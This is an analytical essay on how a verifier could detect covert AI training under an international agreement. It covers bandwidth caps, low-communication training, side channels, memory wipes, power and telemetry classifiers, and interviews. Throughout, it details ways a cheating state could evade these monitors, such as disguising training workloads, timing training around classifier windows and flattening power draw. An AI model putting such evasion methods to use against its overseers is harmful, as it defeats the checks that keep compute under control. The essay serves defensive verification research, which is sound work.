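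Suppose racks are jointly training a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a full update is 1 terabyte. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second (MB/s), a rack would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send it. Conventional training exchanges an update at every step, and a step might take ten seconds, so the cap would make training about 10,000 times slower.

Inference can run on much less bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's figures for late 2025, when the company processed 480 trillion tokens a month on perhaps 3 million H100e. At 100 H100e to a rack, each rack handled around 6,000 tokens, or about 25 kilobytes of text, a second. The essay therefore suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes a second (KB/s), a hundredth of 10 MB/s.

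The limits would still constrain honest operators. A single video stream at 5 megabits a second would exceed the tighter cap, and 16 would fill the looser one. AI agents that watch a screen also need incoming video. Operators often split a single request between groups of racks, and they would have to rewrite their software to keep it inside one. This looks feasible, because a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest current models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes.

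How much the cap has to slow training depends on how many chips the prover has hidden. Suppose a state has 20 million declared H100e and 1.5 million hidden ones, Plan A's median estimate. If the cap makes training ten times slower, the declared chips are still equivalent to 2 million H100e for training, more than the hidden stock. At a hundredfold slowdown they are equivalent to only 200,000, and tightening the cap further gains little because the hidden chips now provide most of the state's training capacity.

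### Training with few exchanges

The obvious way to train under a cap is to communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for $H$ steps before the groups exchange anything. With $M$ groups that start from weights $\theta$ and end at $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, they share only the average change,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta-\theta_m),$$

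and use it to update the common model. This cuts the traffic by a factor of $H$, and compression can reduce it further.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this approach, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in return for rewards. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. They exchanged updates every 30 steps. For each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant saved the changes it left out and added them to later updates.

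With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model is about 27 gigabytes, which a rack would need about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. Thirty ten-second steps take five minutes, so the rack would take roughly 50 minutes to do five minutes of computing, a tenfold slowdown. At 100 KB/s, sending the update would take just over three days, and the slowdown would be about 900-fold.

The tenfold figure counts only what a rack sends. In Covenant-72B, every participant also downloaded everyone else's updates. With 20 racks under a 10 MB/s cap in each direction, each rack would need over 14 hours to download the other 19 updates. With 1,000 racks, it would need about a month. A central machine could combine the updates first, but each rack selects different numbers to send, so the combined update would be larger than any single one unless the machine compressed it again.

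A frontier data centre would also need thousands of racks. Each Covenant participant processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges. At that rate, 2,000 racks would process 24 billion tokens per round and finish a run of 30 trillion tokens in under 1,300 rounds. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a model needs at least thousands of successive updates to perform well. The racks could process fewer tokens per round to make more updates, but they would then spend even more of their time sending data.

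The limited evidence on model quality favours a cheater. Lidin and colleagues found that their model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. They call the comparison "not fully controlled", since the data and training recipes differed, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, their run used about $5\times10^{23}$ operations, 1/200 of a $10^{26}$-operation run. They also report 70 seconds of communication per round on links limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads, but downloading 19 updates of this size would take ten minutes at that speed, so the real links may have been faster.

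Better-controlled tests have used smaller models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared a Google system with standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). With eight groups of chips, the system matched standard training using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. With 16 groups, a smaller model did slightly worse, though they expect larger models and more data to narrow the gap. Compressing each number in the update to four bits did almost no harm, but compressing to two bits raised the model's error on test data by 32%. Each group was itself a cluster. The hundredfold saving in bandwidth is also far short of the 10,000-fold reduction that a 10 MB/s cap would require.

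Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the savings harm training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says they make the groups' updates combine less well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies drift slightly apart to cut waiting time, and reports results that range from comparable to DiLoCo's to nearly identical. The newest result, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), bears directly on the number of racks. Each copy sends a small part of its weights to a few changing partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. The main test used 32 copies of a model with only 134 million parameters. This research doesn't show that thousands of capped racks could train a frontier model, but it is steadily moving in the cheater's favour, and companies with several data centres have good commercial reasons to continue it.

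The same methods would help an undeclared project spread over many small sites. Baker and colleagues expect this to hamper searches for hidden data centres, but they think whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work.

### Generating data on monitored chips and training on hidden ones

Reinforcement learning lets a cheater train with much less traffic between declared racks. In the previous section's example, a developer generates attempts at tasks on the 95% of its chips under verification and secretly trains on the other 5%. The declared racks run the current model and send out its attempts as text. The hidden cluster, which has its own fast network, picks the most useful attempts, computes an update and returns new weights to the declared racks. A bandwidth cap that lets the declared racks send answers to customers also lets them send these attempts.

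Only the new weights are large, and a full trillion-parameter model would take 116 days to send at 100 KB/s. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes that a developer could divide a smaller model into fairly independent parts of about 3 gigabytes, each of which would take around eight hours to send. Developers now typically update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but the essay argues that a delay of hours would do little harm to training because agents' attempts at tasks are getting longer.

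The argument assumes that a frontier model divides neatly, which nobody has shown. The attempts would also come from an undeclared model, so replay would flag them unless they fitted within its margin of error. According to the essay, that margin is about 1% of output in current prototypes, and a developer could stay within it by sending out only the best 1% of attempts. But the essay also cites an experiment in which performance began to fall when researchers kept only one attempt in 16, so keeping one in 100 might reduce performance considerably.

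A smaller hidden cluster can also use fewer of the attempts generated on the declared racks. If training on an attempt takes about as much chip time as generating it, a cluster with 5% of the developer's chips can use roughly one attempt in 20, and a cluster with 0.5% can use only one in 200. An accurate count of chips at the start of an agreement therefore also limits what a cheater can get from the declared racks.

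The essay names three measures, any one of which would probably defeat the scheme with today's algorithms:

- Verifiers could account for more than 95% of the declared racks' computing or memory, for example by re-running a sample of requests and measuring what they use.
- They could wipe the racks every few minutes, before new weights finish arriving.
- They could make replay accurate enough that less than 0.01% of output escapes it.

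The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that avoid these measures, unless AI was already speeding up the research. The author originally wrote that nobody had demonstrated any of the three at the required level, but in a later note considers network taps and memory wipes probably workable and expects prototypes of some measures within months. These judgements rest on about a week of research and some later conversations.

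### Recording the cable and blocking other signals

A bandwidth cap works only if the capped cable is the only way for data to leave. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya wants the tap on that cable to be as simple as possible, with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. Ideally, the verifier would install several taps from different supply chains and compare their results. Guards or cameras would continuously watch who enters the building, what they touch and how the taps are wired.

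Even a perfect recording of the data misses some information. For instance, a rack could encode a message in the length of the gaps between packets, and the packets' hashes would look normal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes a gateway that removes timing patterns, irregularities in the light signal and data hidden in the packets' address fields. A demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

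Signals can also leave without using the cable. MIRI considers a building that the prover owns, where the verifier installs equipment and sends inspectors. The prover may have hidden transmitters inside its servers. The survey lists published measurements for several kinds of side channel, and the table compares them with the 27-gigabyte size of a compressed update.

| Channel | Measured rate | Time to send 27 GB | Main defences |
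|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits/s at close range | 8 days | Metal enclosure, jamming, radio sensors |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kilobits/s at 0.7 m | 3 days | Metal sheets, microphones |
| Sound through steel | 17 megabits/s through 64 mm | 3.5 hours | Air gaps, vibration isolation |
| Power cables, using software alone | 1 kilobit/s | 7 years | Filters, added noise |

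Hidden equipment could send data over the power cables much faster, at several megabits a second or more. Most of the other rates come from purpose-built laboratory equipment over short distances, so they are physically possible but may be hard for a prover to reach in a guarded building.

MIRI's defence rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry information:

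$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the range of frequencies available, $S$ the strength of the signal and $N$ the strength of the noise. A radio channel 1 gigahertz wide can carry no more than 1 kilobit a second if the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with a metal enclosure and raise the noise with a jammer. Because the verifier generates the noise, it can subtract it from its own sensors' readings and still detect a transmitter. It can also switch the jammer off at unpredictable moments to listen for transmissions.

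Other defences are simpler. Cooling water can fall through open air in a clear tank, which breaks the path for sound and would expose a hidden cable. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. Power cables are harder to secure because commercial filters still let low frequencies through. By MIRI's figures, the 64 cables serving eight racks could together leak up to about 4 megabits a second at those frequencies. Adding noise should reduce the leak to tens of bits a second per cable.

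The survey's target is to limit total leakage to a few kilobits a second. It estimates that the equipment for eight racks worth about $32 million would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. This leaves out guards and inspections, which may well cost more. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the system. MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on it.

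A leak of 5 kilobits a second is far too slow for model weights. A compressed trillion-parameter update would take about 17 months to send, and even a 3-gigabyte part would take 56 days. Text is much smaller. Eight racks that each handle 6,000 tokens a second process a total of about 1.5 megabits of text a second, so the leak could carry about 0.3% of it. That is more than 30 times the 0.01% that the essay on slowing training would allow to escape. A verifier that met MIRI's target would stop racks from training together through side channels, but some reinforcement-learning data could still reach a hidden cluster.

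### Wiping the memory

Wiping limits how much forbidden material a rack can build up. If the cap is $b$, the time between wipes is $T$ and the wipe misses an amount $r$, then the new material that a rack can hold from outside is at most

$$S = bT+r.$$

With a perfect memory wipe once a day, a 10 MB/s cap lets a rack send out up to 864 gigabytes between wipes, nearly a whole trillion-parameter model and far more than a compressed update. A 100 KB/s cap lowers the limit to 8.6 gigabytes, too little for the compressed update. The rack can also train by itself between wipes, but each wipe erases whatever it hasn't sent out under the same cap. After the wipe, the verifier lets approved weights back in through a fast link.

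The verifier also needs proof that the prover has wiped everything. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the prover has to calculate enough numbers to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A prover that had kept other data in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing number, which is slow because each number is derived from several earlier ones. All the memory has to be full at the same time, or the prover could move its data between devices during the wipe.

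In a discouraging first test, the firm tried to fill a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s. The speed collapsed after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole drive took about 95 minutes. This suggests that a system built on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, with 15 terabytes of drives, would take 24 hours or more, though that figure extrapolates from one slow drive and assumes that the drives fill one after another. The firm estimates that a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack, would take about 43 minutes without drives.

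The wipe also misses some memory. Drives contain spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and one reader of Amodo's figures calculated that over 100 terabytes might remain unwiped across a full rack. If that is right, $r$ would be large enough for about a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model, and the wipe would be almost useless against a prover that controlled its drives. Amodo hopes to reduce the unwiped total to below 1 gigabyte, mainly by running a minimal operating system during the wipe, but that wouldn't remove the spare capacity inside the drives.

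The best fix is probably to keep drives out of the racks, as one of Plan A's authors suggests. This removes the slowest part of the wipe and most of the unreachable memory. The same author proposes cutting the power to clear ordinary memory, or reusing the old backend cables to connect the racks to servers that the verifier controls, which could fill the racks with random data in minutes. Amodo plans to test filling several drives at once and wiping only part of a system each time.

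A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of an honest operator's computing time if done once a day, and 12% if done every six hours. Wiping every few minutes, which the essay on slowing training calls for as a standalone defence, is impossible unless the wipe becomes much faster. Daily wipes could still be worthwhile when combined with a tight cap.

### Which limits money can move

Spending more money doesn't let the prover exceed the Shannon–Hartley limit. A stronger transmitter would carry more information, but the verifier's sensors would also detect it more easily. However, a state that designs its own data centre can pay to have cables or equipment put into walls, floors and pipes before the verifier arrives. MIRI notes that inspectors can compare standard parts with an official design more easily than they can check a structure. The verifier can respond by bringing its own enclosures and leaving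 gaps between the racks and everything else. At MIRI's prices, this would cost far less than rebuilding a data centre around hidden channels.

Hidden transmitters inside the servers are harder to deal with. Inspectors can take a few randomly chosen racks apart, and the sampling formula for replay also applies to this check. A sample of ten racks has a 99.9% chance of including a modified one if half of all racks are modified, and about a 10% chance if one in a hundred is. A prover that wanted its racks to train together over side channels would have to modify a large share of them, which favours the verifier. But destroying the ten racks would cost around $40 million, and the formula holds only if inspectors recognise a modified rack when they see one. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or hidden hardware would have the advantage.

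A wealthy prover could also threaten the timed memory test by buying faster hardware. Amodo's test processor can do about 41,000 calculations in the millisecond allowed for an answer, and the firm designed the test so that recalculating each missing number takes at least 65,536. A prover with special hardware only twice as fast could therefore cheat. If the firm's scaling rule holds, the verifier can make recalculation take a thousand times more calculations while making the wipe only about 2.6 times longer. But the longer calculation needs more working memory, which is itself hard to wipe.

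The least secure limit is the amount of communication that training requires. Physics restricts how many bits leave a rack, but nothing fixes how much a model can learn from each bit, and a rich state can pay good researchers to improve this in secret. If they found a method that needed a thousand times less traffic than Covenant-72B's, an update for a trillion-parameter model would shrink to 27 megabytes. It would pass through a 100 KB/s cap in under five minutes, which is about as long as the computation between exchanges takes. The verifier would have little room to tighten the cap, because a rack serving ordinary text already uses about a quarter of it.

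## Power meters and chip telemetry

Replay checks the work a prover declares, and a bandwidth cap limits what its racks can exchange, but neither measures how busy the chips are. A prover might declare a modest amount of inference and use the rest of the chips' time for undeclared work. Since every calculation takes electricity, a verifier could compare a data centre's power draw with what the declared work should need. It could also look for patterns in the power draw typical of training. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the second approach works much better than the first, at least against the evasion methods tried so far.

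### Readings from inside and outside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed through a software interface called NVML. These readings, known as telemetry, cost almost nothing to collect and don't expose the model or its data. But they reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the operator could invent readings, or record them during permitted work and replay them later.

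Baker and colleagues would avoid this weakness by attaching separate devices, such as power meters, to the outside of the chips. If the verifier owns and seals the meter, the prover can't forge the readings. But the prover still controls everything behind the meter and can arrange its work so that a true reading looks innocent.

### How much computing a power reading can hide

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how many hidden operations a prover could run before its energy use exceeded what honest work might use. This is difficult because operations differ in how much energy they use. Multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors than multiplying two arbitrary numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy than 32-bit. A small number of high-energy operations can therefore produce the same reading as a large number of low-energy ones.

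Over a given period, a chip uses energy

$$E = r_d C_d + r_c C_c + E_0.$$

Here $C_d$ and $C_c$ are the numbers of declared and covert operations, $r_d$ and $r_c$ are the average energy per operation for each, and $E_0$ is the energy for everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling. The verifier measures only $E$. Kimpson and colleagues assume it has used other means, such as replay, to confirm that the declared work ran. It also knows the lowest and highest possible values of $r_d$, $r_c$ and $E_0$, marked "min" and "max". It can raise an alarm only if $E$ exceeds the most energy an honest operator could use, $r_d^{\max} C_d + E_0^{\max}$.

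The prover's best plan is to do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and spend the saved energy on the cheapest covert operations. The hidden work is then at most

$$C_c \le \frac{(r_d^{\max}-r_d^{\min})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_c^{\min}},$$

where $\Delta E_0 = E_0^{\max}-E_0^{\min}$ is the uncertainty about the overhead.

The covert work also has to fit on the chip. Let $C_{\max}$ be the most operations the chip could do in the period using the declared number format, $h = C_d/C_{\max}$ the share of this capacity that the declared work takes up, and $\gamma$ the speed of the covert format relative to the declared one. The remaining time has room for $(1-h)\gamma C_{\max}$ covert operations. The hidden share of capacity can't exceed the smaller of the two limits:

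$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,sh+b,\ (1-h)\gamma\,\right], \qquad s=\frac{r_d^{\max}-r_d^{\min}}{r_c^{\min}}, \qquad b=\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_c^{\min}C_{\max}}.$$

The energy limit rises with $h$ because more declared work provides more cover, and the time limit falls because less of the chip is free. The prover chooses $h$, so the verifier has to assume the value at which the two limits meet. As long as $b$ is smaller than $\gamma$, this gives a worst case of

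$$\beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured this energy use on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. They multiplied large matrices in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input values, and recorded the energy each used. Changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the input values altered it by a factor of 1.9. Where the chip kept the data made only a 4% difference. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, it can place the energy per operation between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The overhead is uncertain by about 41 watts, mainly because an idle chip draws more power just after heavy work than when it is cold.

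Researchers measured how much extra energy covert work uses by adding hidden multiplications to a fixed ten-second task. 8-bit multiplications by zero used the least, at about 0.51 picojoules each. The A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so $\gamma = 2$.

With these numbers, $\beta^*$ is 1.16, which occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The chip would spend the other 58% of its time on covert operations at double speed. Once the declared work exceeds 42%, the lack of free time already rules out everything the energy reading would.

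The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, and a real prover may not reach every favourable extreme at once, so the team built an attack to test it. An honest run used input values that take more energy to process. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on values that take less, and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. The cheating run hid 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm threshold. The true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and protection is weak even at the lower figure.

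The verifier could re-run the declared work on its own chips and measure the energy, which would lower the bound $\beta^*$ to 0.34. But this works only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the prover's chips, because voltage changes with clock speed and affects how much energy each operation uses. Without that knowledge, the bound stays close to 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but nobody has a method ready to deploy.

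It is also reasonable to assume that a covert project needs to multiply by numbers other than zero. Kimpson and colleagues measured parts of a real language model processing text in 8-bit form and found a minimum energy of 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the earlier figure. Combining this higher figure with re-running lowers the bound to 0.071, and excluding the idle states of a cold chip lowers it further to 0.059. If the verifier can't re-run anything, using only the higher energy figure for covert work gives a bound of about 0.40 by the same formula.

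All these figures come from one chip model. The researchers couldn't control the clock speed, and they read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. An external meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion.

### A year of hidden work on 100,000 H100e

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them could do about $3.1\times10^{27}$ in a year. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations.

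| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden share | Hidden operations a year | Equivalent Llama 3.1 405B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and declared number format | 1.16 | $3.6\times10^{27}$ | 95 |
| The same, with covert work in 16-bit | 0.66 | $2.1\times10^{27}$ | 54 |
| Energy cost of re-run work, at a known clock speed | 0.34 | $1.1\times10^{27}$ | 28 |
| The same, with covert work as costly as the measured model | 0.071 | $2.2\times10^{26}$ | 6 |
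| The same, with cold idle states excluded | 0.059 | $1.8\times10^{26}$ | 5 |

The totals are rough because Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data centre, where the prover can divide the declared work among chips as it likes. The table assumes that an H100 hides the same share as an A100.

The 16-bit figure is more realistic for frontier training than the one in the first row, since Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit arithmetic workable for training a frontier model from scratch. It still assumes that the chips always run at their peak rate, while large training runs typically reach around 40% of that. If the declared work also ran at 40%, the formula's worst case would fall from 0.66 to about 0.31, or 25 Llama-sized runs.

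Even the lowest figure is nearly twice $10^{26}$ operations, the reporting threshold for training runs in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. A verifier with all the extra knowledge in the table could rely on power readings only for clusters of up to about 21,000 H100e if it wanted to keep the hidden total below one Llama-sized run a year. The prover would also need to combine the hidden work into one run, and a tight cap on the network between racks would make that difficult.

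### Recognising training from telemetry

A verifier may not need to know how much the chips compute if it can tell that they are training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, with two kinds of evader in mind. The first is a cloud tenant that wants to hide training from the cloud company. The company can trust the readings because the tenant controls only its own programs, not the operating system or the hardware. The second is a hardware operator that owns the chips and wants to hide training from a regulator. This operator controls all the software, so the regulator can't trust the readings unless something inside the chip protects them.

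The researchers sampled nine NVML signals once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine Nvidia models, including ordinary training and inference, runs designed to disguise the workload, and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. They calculated 166 features from each short window of readings and used them to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from everything else. It was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection, missing about 1.1% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

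They then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises to fool the current classifier and retrained it on the results. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had already seen. In a harder test, they left one type of disguise out of the training data to see whether the classifier would still recognise it.

| Round | Disguise | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining, with that disguise left out |
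|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over up to eight chips | 71–100% | about 100% |
| 5 | Attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

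In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier. One evasion ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. The hardest evasion to detect combined a lot of inference with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

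Rahman and Tajdari describe this round as a disaster scenario in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Against a state with a good intelligence service, it seems more sensible to treat this as the normal case, especially since the researchers have released their classifier. A LessWrong reply, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, takes the same view. It proposes publishing the method but keeping measurement times and sample choices secret and changeable, so that the prover couldn't fit its training around known windows.

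At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, 100,000 chips doing honest inference would produce about 3,000 false flags each time the verifier checked them. If a prover disguised its training so well that the classifier caught only 6% of it, the same number of chips would produce about 6,000 flags. A verifier that knew the honest rate for that data centre would easily notice the difference, but the prover could raise that rate beforehand, as it could with innocent mismatches in replay. Rahman and Tajdari give no false-alarm rates for the individual rounds, so we don't know whether retraining made honest work more likely to trigger a flag.

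When a hardware operator is being monitored, the results depend on three guarantees. The chip must protect the readings from tampering until the monitoring program collects them, sign them with a key built into the hardware in a way that prevents the operator from replaying old ones, and check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. These guarantees are hard to provide when the operator has the chips in its own building and can pay a laboratory to work on them for years. A state that makes its own chips could also build in a way to bypass all three.

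### Watching the power from outside

External sensors don't depend on those guarantees. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier told training, inference and unrelated work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing the classifier on each one after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the other, which again mixed LoRA with inference. A rule that looks for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised that to at least 98%. They developed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one.

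A probe on every chip would be a large installation, and the verifier would need regular access to it. A meter for the whole building would be much simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the rhythm of its power use. Thousands of chips training together calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, roughly once a second. The method, borrowed from sonar, divides a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and looks for a frequency that stands out and drifts only slowly from one piece to the next. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two power readings a second.

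Of the eight disguises tested, only large random changes in the amount of work per step hid training well. The best version hid 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, though, the verifier could combine many weak signs and catch 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a test on a very small model, this disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93%.

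Nobody has yet tried this on a real data centre, and the simulated inference follows the researchers' own model. Other repetitive work, including some honest inference, can also trigger the alarm. If the agreement permits small training runs, the verifier would have to work out whether a repeating pattern comes from a permitted run or something larger.

### What a larger budget buys

A rich prover can accept much more waste than a company could. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. With the random-work disguise, a project that needs 10,000 H100e would need about 19,300, adding roughly $370 million at $40,000 per H100e. A state could afford that. If it couldn't get more chips, a three-month run would take nearly six months, and the verifier would have more time to find it.

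The 13% chance of escaping for a day also doesn't apply to every prover. Kimpson and colleagues drew the rhythm of each run at random, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the disguise worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3. If all the escapes came from that range, about a third of the runs within it escaped. A prover with its own copy of the detector could choose a rhythm in that range and test its disguise beforehand. It might do better still with the low-communication training methods described in the previous section, because racks that rarely exchange updates don't need to keep the same rhythm. The power swings of hundreds of unsynchronised racks would largely average out at the building's meter, although meters on individual racks could still detect them. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test that kind of training.

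Energy storage could flatten the power draw without slowing training. Batteries or similar devices would discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips communicate. The storage would be expensive to install and maintain, but the verifier can counter it cheaply by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too.

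The energy bound is easier to defeat with money, because the prover can declare more chips than it needs. Chips that are busy 42% of the time leave the most room for hidden work, and a poor operator couldn't afford to leave so much capacity unused. The verifier could require high declared use, and at 90% the formula allows hidden work to use at most 20% of capacity in 8-bit, or 10% in 16-bit. But a larger cluster can still hide more work in total at the same percentage. Buying better meters wouldn't help, because Kimpson and colleagues' bound already assumes a perfect one.

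A prover might also use chips that the verifier has never measured. Re-running declared work on the same model of A100 leaves a bound of about 0.3. If the verifier has to use another manufacturer's chip, the difference in energy use could raise the bound to about 0.54. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did very well on Nvidia models left out of its training data, but they tested no chips from Huawei, Google or AMD. The simplest remedy is for the verifier to require samples of every chip type before the prover uses it, and to compare them with chips taken at random from the data centre.

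The prover has to use energy to compute, whatever its budget. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, a Llama-sized run takes about 27 gigawatt-hours, or 3 megawatts for a year. The electricity would cost only a few million dollars, which wouldn't deter anyone. Whether the verifier notices the run depends on how much other computing is happening. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts. If the idle power of each chip is uncertain by 41 watts, as on the A100, that uncertainty alone adds up to 4 megawatts and could hide the whole run. But if the declared work should need only 5 megawatts, an extra 3 would be hard to explain.

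The energy chips use per operation also falls with each generation, and it is still far above the physical minimum. A state that secretly built a more efficient chip could therefore hide more work than the verifier's formula allows. But it would need better chip designers and factories than the rest of the industry has, which is much harder than buying extra chips or wasting half their capacity.

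## Interviews and lie detection

People who work on a covert project know things that power meters can't record, such as who ordered the chips and which ministry paid. A verifier can wait for a worker to come forward, interview workers, or use a lie-detection machine. In Iraq, a defector came forward and helped inspectors, although most of the covert programme's 27,000 workers kept quiet.

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification. Both may fail together against a state, because an employee too frightened to contact an inspector will probably also be too frightened to tell the truth in an interview.

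### Whistleblowers and interviews

Governments can make whistleblowing easier and more rewarding. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection, protection across borders, and money for information that proves correct. Their precedent is the US financial regulator, the SEC, which pays informants 10-30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In 2016 three people shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money, in a case that ended in a $415 million settlement.

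Rewards like these cost the verifier far less than they would cost a covert project to match. Suppose the verifier offers $50 million and a new life abroad to the first person who proves that a covert project exists. It pays only once, and only if the information is true. To match that offer for each of 2,000 insiders, the project would have to spend $100 billion, five times the cost of the chips in Plan A's Chinese branch.

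But a state that controls its employees' phones, travel and families doesn't have to outbid the verifier to keep them quiet. The SEC's informants could hire lawyers and rely on courts their employer didn't control. Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined adversary might physically or digitally stop employees from reaching the verifier, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a possible solution.

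Interviews could help simply by giving informants cover. If inspectors see 200 employees a month in private, the state can't tell which one passed on a secret. That protection disappears if an official sits in or the state has bugged the room. Inspectors therefore need to choose the place, bring their own interpreters and talk to everyone for about the same length of time.

An interviewer can also catch a lie without special equipment. If a company claims that a data centre was closed for repairs in March, inspectors could separately ask 30 technicians who worked nights that month which machines they moved and when the power was off, then compare the answers with each other and with the site's records. The company can prepare its staff for the obvious questions, but it has to invent and rehearse many more details as the number of witnesses grows. A small group with a simple cover story is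 much easier to prepare, which may be one reason Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblower programmes.

### What a polygraph can do

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers that the person is lying if they react more strongly to the questions that matter than to others asked for comparison.

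In 2008 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, reviewed the polygraph and newer methods of lie detection. The department released the report only after a ten-year appeal (Aftergood 2021, *Quest for Truth*, Federation of American Scientists). JASON concluded that polygraphs can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concern a specific incident, but aren't useful for screening people when there is no particular incident to ask about.

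The US National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph shows why screening is so difficult, using a hypothetical organisation with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would flag about 1,600 people in total, so only one in 200 of those flagged would be a spy. The other two spies would pass. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

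A second test would help only if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. In that case, about 6 spies and 255 innocent employees would fail both. But if the innocent employees failed the first test because they are naturally nervous, most of them would fail again.

The same test is much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose satellite images point to a particular building, and one of its 20 managers must have approved the delivery of chips. A test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of honest people would flag about four managers, each with roughly a one-in-five chance of being the one who approved the delivery. Inspectors could then look at those managers' records and travel, which they couldn't reasonably do for 1,600 people.

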